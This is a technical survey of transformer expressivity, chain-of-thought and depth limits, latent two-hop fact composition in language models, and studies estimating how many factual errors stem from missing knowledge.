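The permutation problem is probably outside TC0. Barrington showed in 1986 that a shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a sequence of permutations of five items, whose composition gives the answer. If a TC0 circuit could compose these permutations, combining the two circuits would solve every NC1 problem at a fixed depth, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. If the classes differ, no transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can correctly compose permutation sequences of every length without generating intermediate steps.

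### The effect of written steps

With a chain of thought, the model can write the running result after each permutation, so each new token requires only one lookup in the table of pairs. The sequence of 64 permutations takes 63 such steps, and a longer sequence takes more tokens.

In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. Let CoT(t) be the problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens. They proved that

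TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

A transformer that writes t tokens before answering can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine can solve any problem that such a transformer can, using memory proportional to t + log n, where n is the length of the input. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to n, the transformer can do any task that needs only a fixed number of internal states, including composing permutations of five items. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially with n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

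The left side relies on an idealised transformer in which attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, each position ignores itself, and the model can normalise selected parts of a hidden state. The right side holds without these features.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for models that store each number in a constant number of bits. Such a model needs only T written tokens to imitate a circuit with T gates. Each token records the output of one gate, and attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs. The model stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark each position, so this construction needs different weights for each input length.

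Very short chains add little computational power. If a model writes c log₂ n tokens using only two symbols, there are n^c possible chains, few enough for a circuit to check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. Ten such tokens allow 1,024 chains, but a thousand allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far too many to check. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that a chain of logarithmic length keeps a transformer within TC0, under the same conditions on its arithmetic. Filler tokens do not help either, as long as their number grows only polynomially, because the model processes them all in parallel.

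*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) also gives a lower limit on how many steps a single transformer layer must write out to apply a function repeatedly. If the function has n possible inputs, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)), where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of the hidden state and p the number of bits per number. Quadrupling n therefore doubles this lower limit.

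### Adding layers instead of tokens

A model can also gain serial steps by running more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that one set of weights can compose permutations at any length if the model repeats a block of eight layers once per round and then runs nine final layers. Widening the hidden states is much less effective, because a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 as long as its width grows only polynomially.

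The same idea applies to checking whether a path connects two points in a network. In each round, the model doubles the length of the paths it can detect by checking whether two paths it has already found meet. This takes 18 layers plus two per round, so a 32-layer model can run seven rounds, which is enough for a network of 128 points.

However, for n points, the method needs n³ empty tokens in the input, where the model can record its intermediate results. For 128 points, that is about 2.1 million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points and call this limit "practically unbounded", but the input would need about 10²⁸ empty tokens. The method also uses some attention heads that can attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models do not have.

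Even logarithmic depth is probably not enough for the hardest problems in P, such as deciding whether a set of if-then rules of a certain simple form can all be satisfied at once. A transformer with logarithmic depth could solve this problem only if every problem in P could be solved very quickly in parallel, which most theorists doubt.

### A limit that does not depend on a conjecture

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit on models with several layers without assuming that any complexity classes differ. In their task, the prompt contains L lookup tables, and the result from each table helps determine which entry to read in the next. The tables appear in reverse order of use.

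This order is difficult for a decoder, the usual type of language model, in which each token can read only earlier ones. When the model processes the first table in the prompt, it cannot yet know which entry it will need. They proved that a decoder with L layers cannot solve the task if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here n is the length of the prompt, H the number of attention heads, d the dimension of each head and p the number of bits per number. A very small model with L + 1 layers can solve the same task, and so can a one-layer model that writes out its steps. An encoder, in which every token can read every other, needs only about log L layers, so the difficulty comes partly from tokens reading in only one direction.

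The result is certain, but it applies only to enormous prompts. For a model with 32 heads, 128 dimensions per head and 16 bits per number, H × d × p is 65,536. Even with a single layer, the exponent is 1/16, so the theorem applies only if the prompt has at least 65,536¹⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. More layers would require an even longer prompt. The theorem proves that an extra layer can make a difference, but it does not rule out anything for a model of ordinary size reading a real prompt.

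### Why a probe cannot make up for missing steps

A TC0 circuit can compute a linear probe's output, and a small nonlinear probe adds only another layer or two, so the model and probe together still have a fixed depth. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such probe can recover the composition of permutations at every length, regardless of which layer it reads or how much training data it has.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a closely related result in *Ceiling of a Task*. They show that a circuit of fixed depth can replicate any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times with some shallow processing in between. Their theorem is about the model's outputs, but the argument extends to hidden states because Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit has to compute every hidden state on the way to the output.

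Showing the model a candidate answer does not avoid the problem. If a truth probe could reliably tell whether a proposed permutation was correct, a researcher could run 120 copies of the model and probe in parallel, one for each possible answer, and pick the candidate with the highest score. Because 120 is fixed, this would solve the permutation problem at a fixed depth, so such a probe cannot exist if the classes differ.

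A more powerful probe would not help either if it reads only one hidden state. With logarithmic precision, that state has at most n^c possible values, so a lookup table can replace any such probe. This step needs a slightly stronger conjecture, because the table may differ for each input length. Real hidden states are too large for this argument to matter much in practice. A state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, so the table would need 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ entries.

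A powerful probe that reads the hidden states at every position could recover the original permutations and compose them itself, so its success would not show that the model had composed them.

The theory therefore explains how a model can know all 14,400 entries in the table, read every permutation in the prompt and still lack the answer. If the model fails more often on longer sequences, a correctness probe could still predict many of its failures from length alone.

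Writing out the steps makes the answer readable again. He and colleagues prove that, for any model, some shallow circuit that reads only the question and the finished chain of thought can be at least as accurate as the model is after writing that chain. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that probes improved as a model approached its answer, although the mathematics problems they used may not need as many dependent steps as the permutation problem.

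### Random inputs and partial answers

If a problem is outside TC0, no shallow circuit can solve every case, but one might still solve almost all of them. He et al. therefore define a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy a shallow circuit can reach on a given distribution of inputs.

For permutations, random sequences are essentially as hard as any others. Suppose we want to compose g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. We can choose random permutations r₁, …, rₙ, let r₀ be the permutation that changes nothing, and replace each gᵢ with

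rᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ rᵢ

where r⁻¹ undoes r. When we compose the new sequence, each r cancels with its neighbour, leaving g₁g₂…gₙrₙ. We can then undo rₙ to get the original answer. The new sequence is completely random, and we can make all the replacements in parallel. A shallow circuit that solved nearly all random sequences could therefore solve every sequence, by disguising it in several ways and taking the most common answer.

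He and colleagues cite a still stronger result for the 60 even permutations of five items, those made with an even number of swaps. On long random sequences of these, no shallow circuit can do noticeably better than guessing, which succeeds one time in 60. This result must also depend on TC0 and NC1 being different, because if they were the same, a shallow circuit could solve the problem completely.

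Including the odd permutations makes a partial answer possible. The result is odd exactly when the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations, and a TC0 circuit can count them. This rules out half of the 120 candidates and raises the chance of guessing correctly to 1 in 60. A probe could therefore beat chance on a model that had counted the odd permutations but not composed the sequence, even though the model had not computed the full answer.

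### Shortcuts that solve the whole problem

Some tasks that look serial can be solved completely with few layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studies machines that read a sequence and update an internal state at each step. It defines a shortcut as a network that gives the same results as the machine with far fewer layers than there are steps. For any such machine, combining steps in pairs gives a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

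A fixed number of layers is enough for some machines, however long the input. For example, a model can find the time on a clock after a long list of changes by adding them all at once, because their order does not matter. A fixed number is also enough for some tasks where order does matter, if they break down into counting and a simple kind of memory that later inputs can overwrite. Tracking permutations of five items cannot be broken down this way. People may solve both the clock and permutation problems one step at a time, even though only the permutation problem requires it.

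Training may also fail to find a shortcut that exists. He and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on sequences from three systems, each with 60 possible answers, and tested them without a chain of thought on sequences of 128 items. The models were perfect at addition on a 60-hour clock but did no better than guessing on the even permutations of five items. The third system combined the even permutations of four items with a five-hour clock. A shallow circuit can solve this task, but the models were right only a quarter of the time. They had learned the part of the answer that does not depend on order, which left four possibilities, and guessed among them.

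### Depth in trained models

The theorems allow any fixed model to succeed up to some length, so researchers have trained models to see where that length falls. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 even permutations of five items. For each depth, they took the best of several training runs and found the last position at which the model was at least 95% accurate. The results roughly followed

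number of layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

According to this formula, 64 permutations require about 13 layers, and 24 layers are enough for a little over 300. Doubling the sequence length requires about five more layers, close to the four in the theoretical construction. Increasing the width was far less efficient, since with six layers it had to grow exponentially with sequence length.

Models trained by He and colleagues with two, four and eight layers kept the running result correct for about 8, 30 and 110 permutations, respectively. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives only about 31 for eight layers, roughly what He and colleagues' models reached with four. The two groups trained and scored their models differently, so the maximum length in such experiments depends on more than the number of layers.

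Other results show that trained models can fall short of what theory predicts. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) tested models on sequences of 64 steps, for which its theory predicts that about six layers are enough. For more than half of the machines tested, at least one model met the paper's accuracy target, but the number of layers did not always match the prediction. For some machines, even the deepest models tried were not accurate enough.

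Models trained to write out their steps also do less than theory allows. He and colleagues found that models trained to write only some of the running results did no better than guessing, and that models did better only when they wrote one for every permutation. In theory, writing every second result should be enough, because each pass would then have to combine only two more permutations.

Villuri and colleagues' probes and models both did badly at tracking an ant over four to six moves. Combining the moves in pairs would take at most three rounds for a path that short, so the depth limit is unlikely to be the reason. It is also unlikely to explain why Poulis and colleagues' probes failed on equations with three operations. If the answers were missing from the hidden states, the models had probably not learned a method that fits into one pass, and further training might fix that without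 adding layers.

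## Experiments on answers computed without written reasoning

In principle, a 32-layer model has more than enough layers to combine two facts in one forward pass. Researchers use two-hop questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", to test whether models do this. The model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then recall that he married Yoko Ono. A model that may write out its steps can name Lennon first, but if it must answer immediately, Lennon can appear only in its hidden states.

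A wrong answer to such a question can have at least three causes, and each needs its own test:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| A component fact is missing | Ask for each fact separately | The model fails one of the single questions |
| The middle result arrives too late | Insert the middle result at an earlier layer | The answer becomes correct |
| The problem has too many steps for the model's depth | Add steps while keeping each one easy, and compare models with different numbers of layers | Accuracy drops at a length that grows with the number of layers |

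### Traces of the middle entity

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the unnamed entity inside Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 questions of 52 types, including "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the middle entity is Stevie Wonder. They took the hidden state h at the end of the phrase that describes him and decoded it with the model's output matrix, W:

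recall = log softmax(W · norm(h)), read at the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

They then changed the song to "Thriller" and checked whether recall of Stevie Wonder fell. At the best layer, it fell for 71% of questions in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To test the second hop, they shifted h slightly in the direction that raises recall fastest. If the model uses the middle entity, its answer should become more like its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64% of questions in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest. Larger models were therefore no better at using the middle entity, although they were better at finding it.

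Both tests succeeded together for up to 46% of questions in the smallest model, against 25% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests' separate success rates of 71% and 64% would produce joint success about 45% of the time if the two were independent. The evidence was much stronger for some types of question. When the question asked who leads the country with a given national anthem, the first test succeeded at least 92% of the time and the second at least 82%, whatever the size of the model.

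### A middle entity that arrives too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied failures that missing facts cannot explain. They tested six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, and kept a wrong answer only if the model had answered both of the component questions correctly when asked separately. This left 202 to 595 failures per model.

Biran and colleagues read a hidden state by copying it into another prompt that leads the model to describe whatever entity the state represents, a method called Patchscopes. In 41% to 78% of the failures, the model named the middle entity when given the state from the end of that entity's description. In Llama 3 8B, the middle entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it did not. Biran and colleagues suggest that by the time a model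 has identified Lennon, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. The averages for other models support this less well, since in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the middle entity became readable slightly earlier in the failures.

Better evidence comes from an intervention called back-patching. The researchers recorded a hidden state at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer. Moving a state from layer 15 to layer 5, for example, sends it through ten layers a second time, and those layers may store the fact required for the answer. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. It adds no facts or written steps, so in these cases the model probably had the necessary facts but did not combine them in a single pass.

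These rates probably overestimate how often lateness is the cause. A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 possible pairs, so some corrections could be luck.

Where the model stores its facts seems to matter more to these failures than how many layers are left once the middle entity becomes readable. In Llama 3 70B's failures, the middle entity became readable at layer 29 of 80 on average. That left about 50 layers, more than the 8-billion-parameter model has in total, so a shortage of layers is not a good explanation. Back-patching still corrected 57% of the failures.

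Patchscopes also gave the final answer in 33% to 65% of the failures, compared with 71% to 86% of the cases where the model answered correctly. It therefore missed some answers that the model was about to give, and it probably missed some in the failures too. A successful reading also does not prove that the original state contained "Yoko Ono", because Patchscopes sends the copied state through further layers, which might complete the second hop themselves. In the other 35% to 67% of failures, neither the output nor Patchscopes gave the answer, although the model knew both component facts.

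### Facts learned in separate documents

Web pages about John Lennon often mention both his songs and his wife, so a model may have learned the combination directly. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on the separate facts, each worded in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers.

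On the other 243 pairs, the models could usually name the city where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps, but all four were at chance without them. In the two open models, the loss on the right city was about the same as the loss on a random city from the test set, so even the output probabilities showed no sign of the answer.

The order in which the layers hold the facts cannot be the whole explanation. If fine-tuning placed each fact in a random layer, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into layers 12–24, but the model still could not combine them. Training a middle layer to represent the unnamed spouse did not help either, because the model learned to do this only for the questions in its training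 data.

The models did answer some questions correctly when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine one invented fact with a real one. In this test, Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that an invented woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and had to say who created her favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without written steps, and about 65% when asked only for the real fact, such as who created Scala. Balesni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model to represent the middle entity as a word to output, a form it may not be able to use to look up another fact.

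In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested this idea by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on altered facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models then stated the new facts correctly 97–100% of the time, and the second facts, such as who was head of state, 86–91% of the time. Missing facts could therefore explain failures on at most 17% of the two-hop questions, but the models failed on 70%.

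In Qwen2.5, the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the country she is a citizen of" remained closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of questions. Shi replaced this state with the one the original model computes when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model and the fine-tuning method. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement depended on inserting the right entity.

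In a separate test on unaltered models, inserting the middle entity worked in the early and middle layers but failed in the late ones, which agrees with the results of Biran and colleagues.

Shi then changed the training so that the models would store new facts in a usable form. If h is the hidden state at the end of the descriptive phrase and e is the original model's state on reading the entity's name, the added penalty is

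‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

A second penalty kept the states for other people unchanged. After this training, the models answered 62–71% of the two-hop questions, although the training data contained none and the models gained no layers. Most of their earlier failures were therefore not due to missing facts or insufficient depth.

The form of the middle entity also limits how well models combine facts from their original training. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, the unaltered models combined these facts 43–51% of the time. Inserting the state for the middle entity raised this to 57–68%. The remaining failures must have another cause, such as a second fact that the model never learned or did not retrieve.

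### Shortcuts and memorised combinations

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining two facts. It might answer "Yoko Ono" only because her name often appears near "Imagine". Biran and colleagues therefore dropped any question that a model still answered correctly when the prompt left out the song or the word "performer". Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found two-hop circuits alongside shortcuts, so a model may use both on the same kind of question.

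Models can rarely succeed when researchers control for shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined facts successfully in only 8.4% of cases and GPT-4o in 7.6%. Success depended heavily on the type of middle entity. When it was a country, the two models succeeded 82.6% and 84.5% of the time. When it was a year, as in a question about who won a prize in the year a certain singer was born, they succeeded only 6.7% and 5.7% of the time. This may be because models have learned many facts whose subject is a country, such as Japan, but few whose subject is a year, such as 1962.

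An average over all questions therefore depends heavily on which relations the researchers chose. In Shi's study, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters combined their own facts 51–54% of the time, far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the 2024 test. This doesn't show that they were better at it, because Shi's questions used different relations and the models may have memorised some of the combinations. The score also seems to count a question as correct if the model answers either of two wordings correctly, since Qwen2.5 scored 54% overall but 51% on one wording and 40% on the other.

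Shi's models reached 62–71% on altered facts, which memorisation cannot explain because the combinations were new. This shows that small models can combine facts without written steps, at least when the middle entity is in the right form. It provides little evidence about how often the strongest models of 2026 do so on ordinary questions. Balesni and colleagues found that the gap between answers with and without written steps may narrow as models grow, but their larger models also date from 2024 or earlier and may have memorised some of the answers.

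### Longer problems answered at once

Many problems need more than two steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks when they write out their reasoning and when they answer directly, usually in a single token. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Task | Guessing | Llama, direct | Llama, written | Qwen, direct | Qwen, written |
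|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | about 0 | 9 | 85 | 20 | 90 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | about 0 | 0 | 66 | 2 | 89 |
| Tracking 3 swapped objects | 33 | 33 | 63 | 27 | 82 |
| Tracking 5 swapped objects | 20 | 16 | 58 | 19 | 84 |
| Tracking 7 swapped objects | 14 | 16 | 45 | 13 | 74 |
| Average of all 25 tasks | – | 46 | 69 | 52 | 77 |

Written steps did not help on every task. They lowered Llama's accuracy from 63% to 53% on one that asks for a film similar to four others. Recommending a film does not require working out one result before the next, so writing out steps does not help the model.

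Tracking swapped objects is a small version of the permutation problem, and 32 layers should be enough for a few swaps. Llama still did no better than guessing, although it could often follow the swaps when it wrote them down. As in the ant task, the model had probably not learned a method that fits into one forward pass.

The table can't show whether the number of layers would limit Llama and Qwen on longer sequences. Testing that would require a model to succeed on short sequences and fail on longer ones, as the small transformers trained specifically on permutations did. Llama and Qwen already fail on the shortest version, so there is no drop in accuracy to compare with the number of layers.

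### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A model can process more tokens before it answers without writing any reasoning, for example when filler tokens such as a row of dots are added. Balesni and colleagues describe earlier work that trained models to use dots in place of written steps. The training was difficult and succeeded only with a particular mix of examples.

Filler tokens give a model more positions to work in, so it could look up several facts or calculate several sums at the same time, but they do not let it complete a longer chain of steps in which each depends on the last. If the model identifies Lennon at layer 20, a later row of filler dots can use his name only from layer 21 onwards. The dots cannot move it back to layer 5, which back-patching can do.

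Repeating the question has the same limit but could help in another way, by letting the model process the details again with the whole question in context. A word problem, for example, often gives the numbers before stating what to calculate. Repetition adds no information, so if it reliably corrects an error, a missing fact probably didn't cause that error.

Training can also teach a model to do in a single pass steps that it previously wrote out. Balesni and colleagues cite work that gradually removed steps from a model's written arithmetic until only a small fraction remained. How much a model can do in one pass therefore depends partly on its training, even when the number of layers stays the same.

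### Copying states from written reasoning

Some hidden states from a written solution might contain information that the model lacks when it answers directly. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this on GSM8K with the same Llama and Qwen models. They had the model write a full solution and saved its hidden states. They then gave it the same question with an instruction to answer directly, replaced the hidden state at the prompt's last token with one of the saved states from the same layer, and let the model continue.

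For over 99% of the questions, at least one copied state led to the right answer, even though the models had answered only 9% and 20% correctly without copying. But the researchers tried every token of the solution at about half of the layers, which means thousands of attempts per question. What the model wrote after the copy is more informative. These are the success rates for Llama:

| What the model wrote | Correct answers (%) |
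|---|---|
| A full solution in words | 62.5 |
| Equations with little text | 51.8 |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6 |
| Only an answer | 10.8 |

Llama's accuracy without any copied state was 8.7%, so copying a state barely helped when the model still answered immediately. Most of the successful states seem to have worked by making the model write out steps despite the instruction.

The position of the states supports this reading. States from the first quarter of a solution succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for states from the last quarter, even though most of the calculations come before the last quarter. Late states did best only when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, which suggests that some of them contained the answer. As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same magnitude, and 20.7% of these attempts still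 gave the right answer. Disrupting the instruction to answer directly may have been enough in those cases.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends the method to all 25 tasks, using three late layers. On average, 17% of the copied states produced the right answer in Llama and 28% in Qwen. The models' ordinary direct answers were right 46% and 52% of the time, so a typical copied state made the model less accurate. The rates also depend on how easy the answer is to guess. In Llama, 47% of the states succeeded on true-or-false expressions but only 4% on identifying geometric shapes.

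A linear probe could distinguish the successful states from the others on new questions, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The researchers then built a direction for each question by averaging its successful states and subtracting half the average of its failed ones. Rotating the direct prompt's last hidden state to point along this direction raised accuracy to 85% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, higher than with full written solutions. The models wrote an average of only 19 tokens per question.

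The paper reasonably concludes that written reasoning is not the shortest route to these answers, but the result does not show that the direct run had already computed them. On arithmetic, the models still wrote steps. Llama averaged 39 tokens on GSM8K and 55 on multi-step arithmetic, so it probably obtained the intermediate results as it wrote.

On true-or-false expressions, Llama wrote only three tokens, but the correct answer may have leaked into the method. The researchers already knew the correct answer and classed a state as successful if it led to that answer. If the answer was "true", the successful states were the ones that made the model output "true", so their average may simply point towards that word.

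Two further results suggest that the direct run did not already contain what these directions supplied. When the researchers used the average direction across all the questions in a task, Llama's accuracy was 46%, the same as when it answered directly. They also trained a predictor to estimate each question's direction from the direct prompt alone. Accuracy again stayed at the level of direct answers, though a better predictor might have found the direction.

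## How much false output comes from absent knowledge

Published estimates of the share of wrong answers that come from missing knowledge range from about 13% to about 96%. The studies used models of very different sizes, different questions, and different tests of a model's knowledge. Missing knowledge can't fully explain a false answer, because a model that lacks a fact could respond "I don't know."

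### Counting errors with and without the knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, counted both kinds of error in Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used short questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. They gave each model three worked examples and had it answer every question six times, once greedily and five times with mild random sampling. An answer was right if the dataset's exact answer appeared in the first five tokens. The researchers took a model to know a fact if all six answers were right, and to lack it if all six were wrong. They left out the few questions with mixed results.

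The researchers then changed the prompt to see whether the models would still answer known questions correctly. One version asked for accurate answers, and another added a chatty plea from an invented character. A third contained typos and described a weak student who needed only half marks. The harshest, called snowballing, began with three wrong worked examples, such as one giving Berlin as the capital of France. Even asking for accuracy caused some errors. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers. The models got 4–24% of known questions wrong, depending on the model and prompt.

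Those percentages are shares of known questions. The published counts also allow an estimate of how many errors come from absent knowledge:

absent share = never right / (never right + known but wrong)

| Model and questions | Never right | Known but wrong: accuracy prompt | Known but wrong: snowballing | Absent share: accuracy prompt (%) | Absent share: snowballing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
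| Llama, TriviaQA | 7,356 | 842 | 1,675 | 90 | 81 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 6,991 | 639 | 2,563 | 92 | 73 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 7,650 | 765 | 2,841 | 91 | 73 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 14,739 | 835 | 1,104 | 95 | 93 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 13,762 | 651 | 1,859 | 95 | 88 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 14,689 | 687 | 1,546 | 96 | 90 |

The other two prompts gave shares of 88–91% on TriviaQA and 94–95% on Natural Questions. These calculations combine counts from different prompts because the "never right" questions come from the original prompt. This probably matters little, since adding an instruction to be accurate corrected the answers to at most 3.2% of those questions under any of the four altered prompts.

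A bigger problem is that six failures are weak evidence that the model lacks a fact. The model reliably answers every known question correctly with the original prompt, so a stored fact that this prompt reliably fails to retrieve counts as absent. Mild sampling also tends to repeat the same answer. Gekhman and colleagues' models, which were about the same size, answered 21% of questions correctly on the first try but 44% at least once in 1,000 tries.

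In one of the paper's examples, Llama said there are 12 pipers in "The Twelve Days of Christmas", when there are 11, and the test classed this as missing knowledge. But the lyrics are all over the web, so Llama could probably have recited the right line.

### Later versions of the test

A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used the same models, datasets and six-answer test, and added prompts that resemble ordinary requests. These prompts caused errors on 4–5% of the known questions in TriviaQA and 7–11% of those in Natural Questions, which again puts the share of errors that come from absent knowledge at 90–92% and 95–96%.

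*HACK* also reports how many questions the model answered correctly in some but not all of the six attempts. For Llama, the count was 816 in TriviaQA and 1,109 in Natural Questions. Even if all of these counted as errors on facts the model knew, the share of errors from absent knowledge with the accuracy prompt would fall from 90% to 82% in TriviaQA and from 95% to 88% in Natural Questions. Leaving these questions out therefore does not explain the high estimates.

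The researchers checked their categories by steering the models towards correct answers. If F is the average internal state behind correct answers and H the average behind wrong ones, they replaced a state E with

E′ = E + α(F − H)

where α sets the strength of the change. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only when the model already has the answer. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions and 5–7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The two groups do differ on average. But steering also failed on about four fifths of the errors where the model had previously been right six times out of six, so its failure on a particular question is not good evidence that the fact is absent.

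Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, found that reading hidden states can also miss known facts. They asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B about the same facts in several wordings and kept the facts the model got right in at least one wording and wrong in another. For example, it correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but when asked what his professional field was, it replied that this was unclear.

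Jiang and colleagues decoded the hidden states at each layer into predictions of the next token. When the model answered correctly, the right answer ranked first 78% of the time at the best layer. When the model answered wrongly, the figure was only 31%, even though it had stored all of these facts. A researcher who relied on this method alone would have concluded that the model lacked many of them.

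The study includes only known facts, so it cannot show what share of all errors involve them. Its definition of an error is also broad. When the researchers sorted about 200 errors by hand, only slightly over half named a wrong person or thing. The others were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty, so they were not necessarily false.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. When a model got a question wrong, they gave it many more chances to answer correctly, using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. With ten paraphrases, the model answered correctly at least once for 62% of the questions it had first got wrong. For 36%, it was always wrong and never expressed doubt. For the remaining 2%, it was never right but expressed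 doubt at least once.

By this test, only 38% of errors could come from absent knowledge. Kim and colleagues call their 36% an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, because trying more paraphrases can only lower it. But some of the correct answers may have been guesses. Llama answered the typical recoverable question correctly only about 13% of the time, and Gemma about 17%. A model with a 5% chance of guessing an answer has a 26% chance of getting it right at least once in six independent tries, and a 79% chance in 30. More attempts therefore reveal more stored facts but also make more absent facts look stored.

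### Why the estimates differ

The table gives the share of errors that meet each study's test for absent knowledge. Several shares are calculated from published counts, and not all of the researchers attribute the errors that meet their test to absent knowledge.

| Study | Model | Questions | Test for absence | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues, 2024 | Three models, 7–9 billion parameters | TriviaQA | Wrong in all six tries | 90–92 |
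| Simhi and colleagues, 2024 | Same | Natural Questions | Same | 95–96 |
| Cheang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Relatives and birth dates | Answer depends little on the person's name | 84–86 |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Three models, 7–9 billion parameters | Spouses, authors, manufacturers, record labels | Wrong in 1,000 tries, and the probe misses too | about 60 |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | TriviaQA, SimpleQA | Wrong in every wording and setting | 36–38 |
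| Calderon and colleagues | Gemma3-1B | Wikipedia facts | Wrong even with the original passage | 87 |
| Calderon and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | Same | Same | 42 |
| Calderon and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Same | Same | under 30 |
| Calderon and colleagues | GPT-5 | Same | Same | 25 |
| Calderon and colleagues | Gemini-3-Pro | Same | Same | 13 |

Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures cause over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, which is the basis for the figure for that model. By contrast, unassociated errors make up 84% of Llama-3-8B's errors in Cheang and colleagues' data. The studies differ in almost every respect, so their results do not conflict.

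The share falls as models get larger. Calderon and colleagues gave all the Gemma3 models the same facts and tests, and the share fell from 87% at 1 billion parameters to 42% at 27 billion. The frontier models continue the trend, although they differ from Gemma3 in more than size.

The test of knowledge may matter just as much. Two of the studies used Llama 3.1 8B and TriviaQA, but one found that 90% of errors met its test and the other found less than 40%. Kim and colleagues' figure also covers SimpleQA and a second model, but the gap is probably mainly because they tried many wordings while Simhi and colleagues used one.

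The choice of questions affects the result even with the same model and test. With the accuracy prompt, Llama's share was 90% on TriviaQA and 95% on Natural Questions. Cheang and colleagues asked for facts such as the names of people's mothers, which are often hard to find even for well-known people. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia because models had probably learned them.

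Letting a model think also raises the share of failures caused by missing facts. The published profiles imply that, without thinking, missing facts account for about 7% of Gemini-3-Pro's failures and 12% of GPT-5's. With thinking, the shares are 13% and 25%, because thinking corrects many recall failures but few failures caused by missing facts. The total number of failures falls by more than half in both models. A higher share of errors due to missing knowledge can therefore reflect better recall.

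### The effect of what users ask

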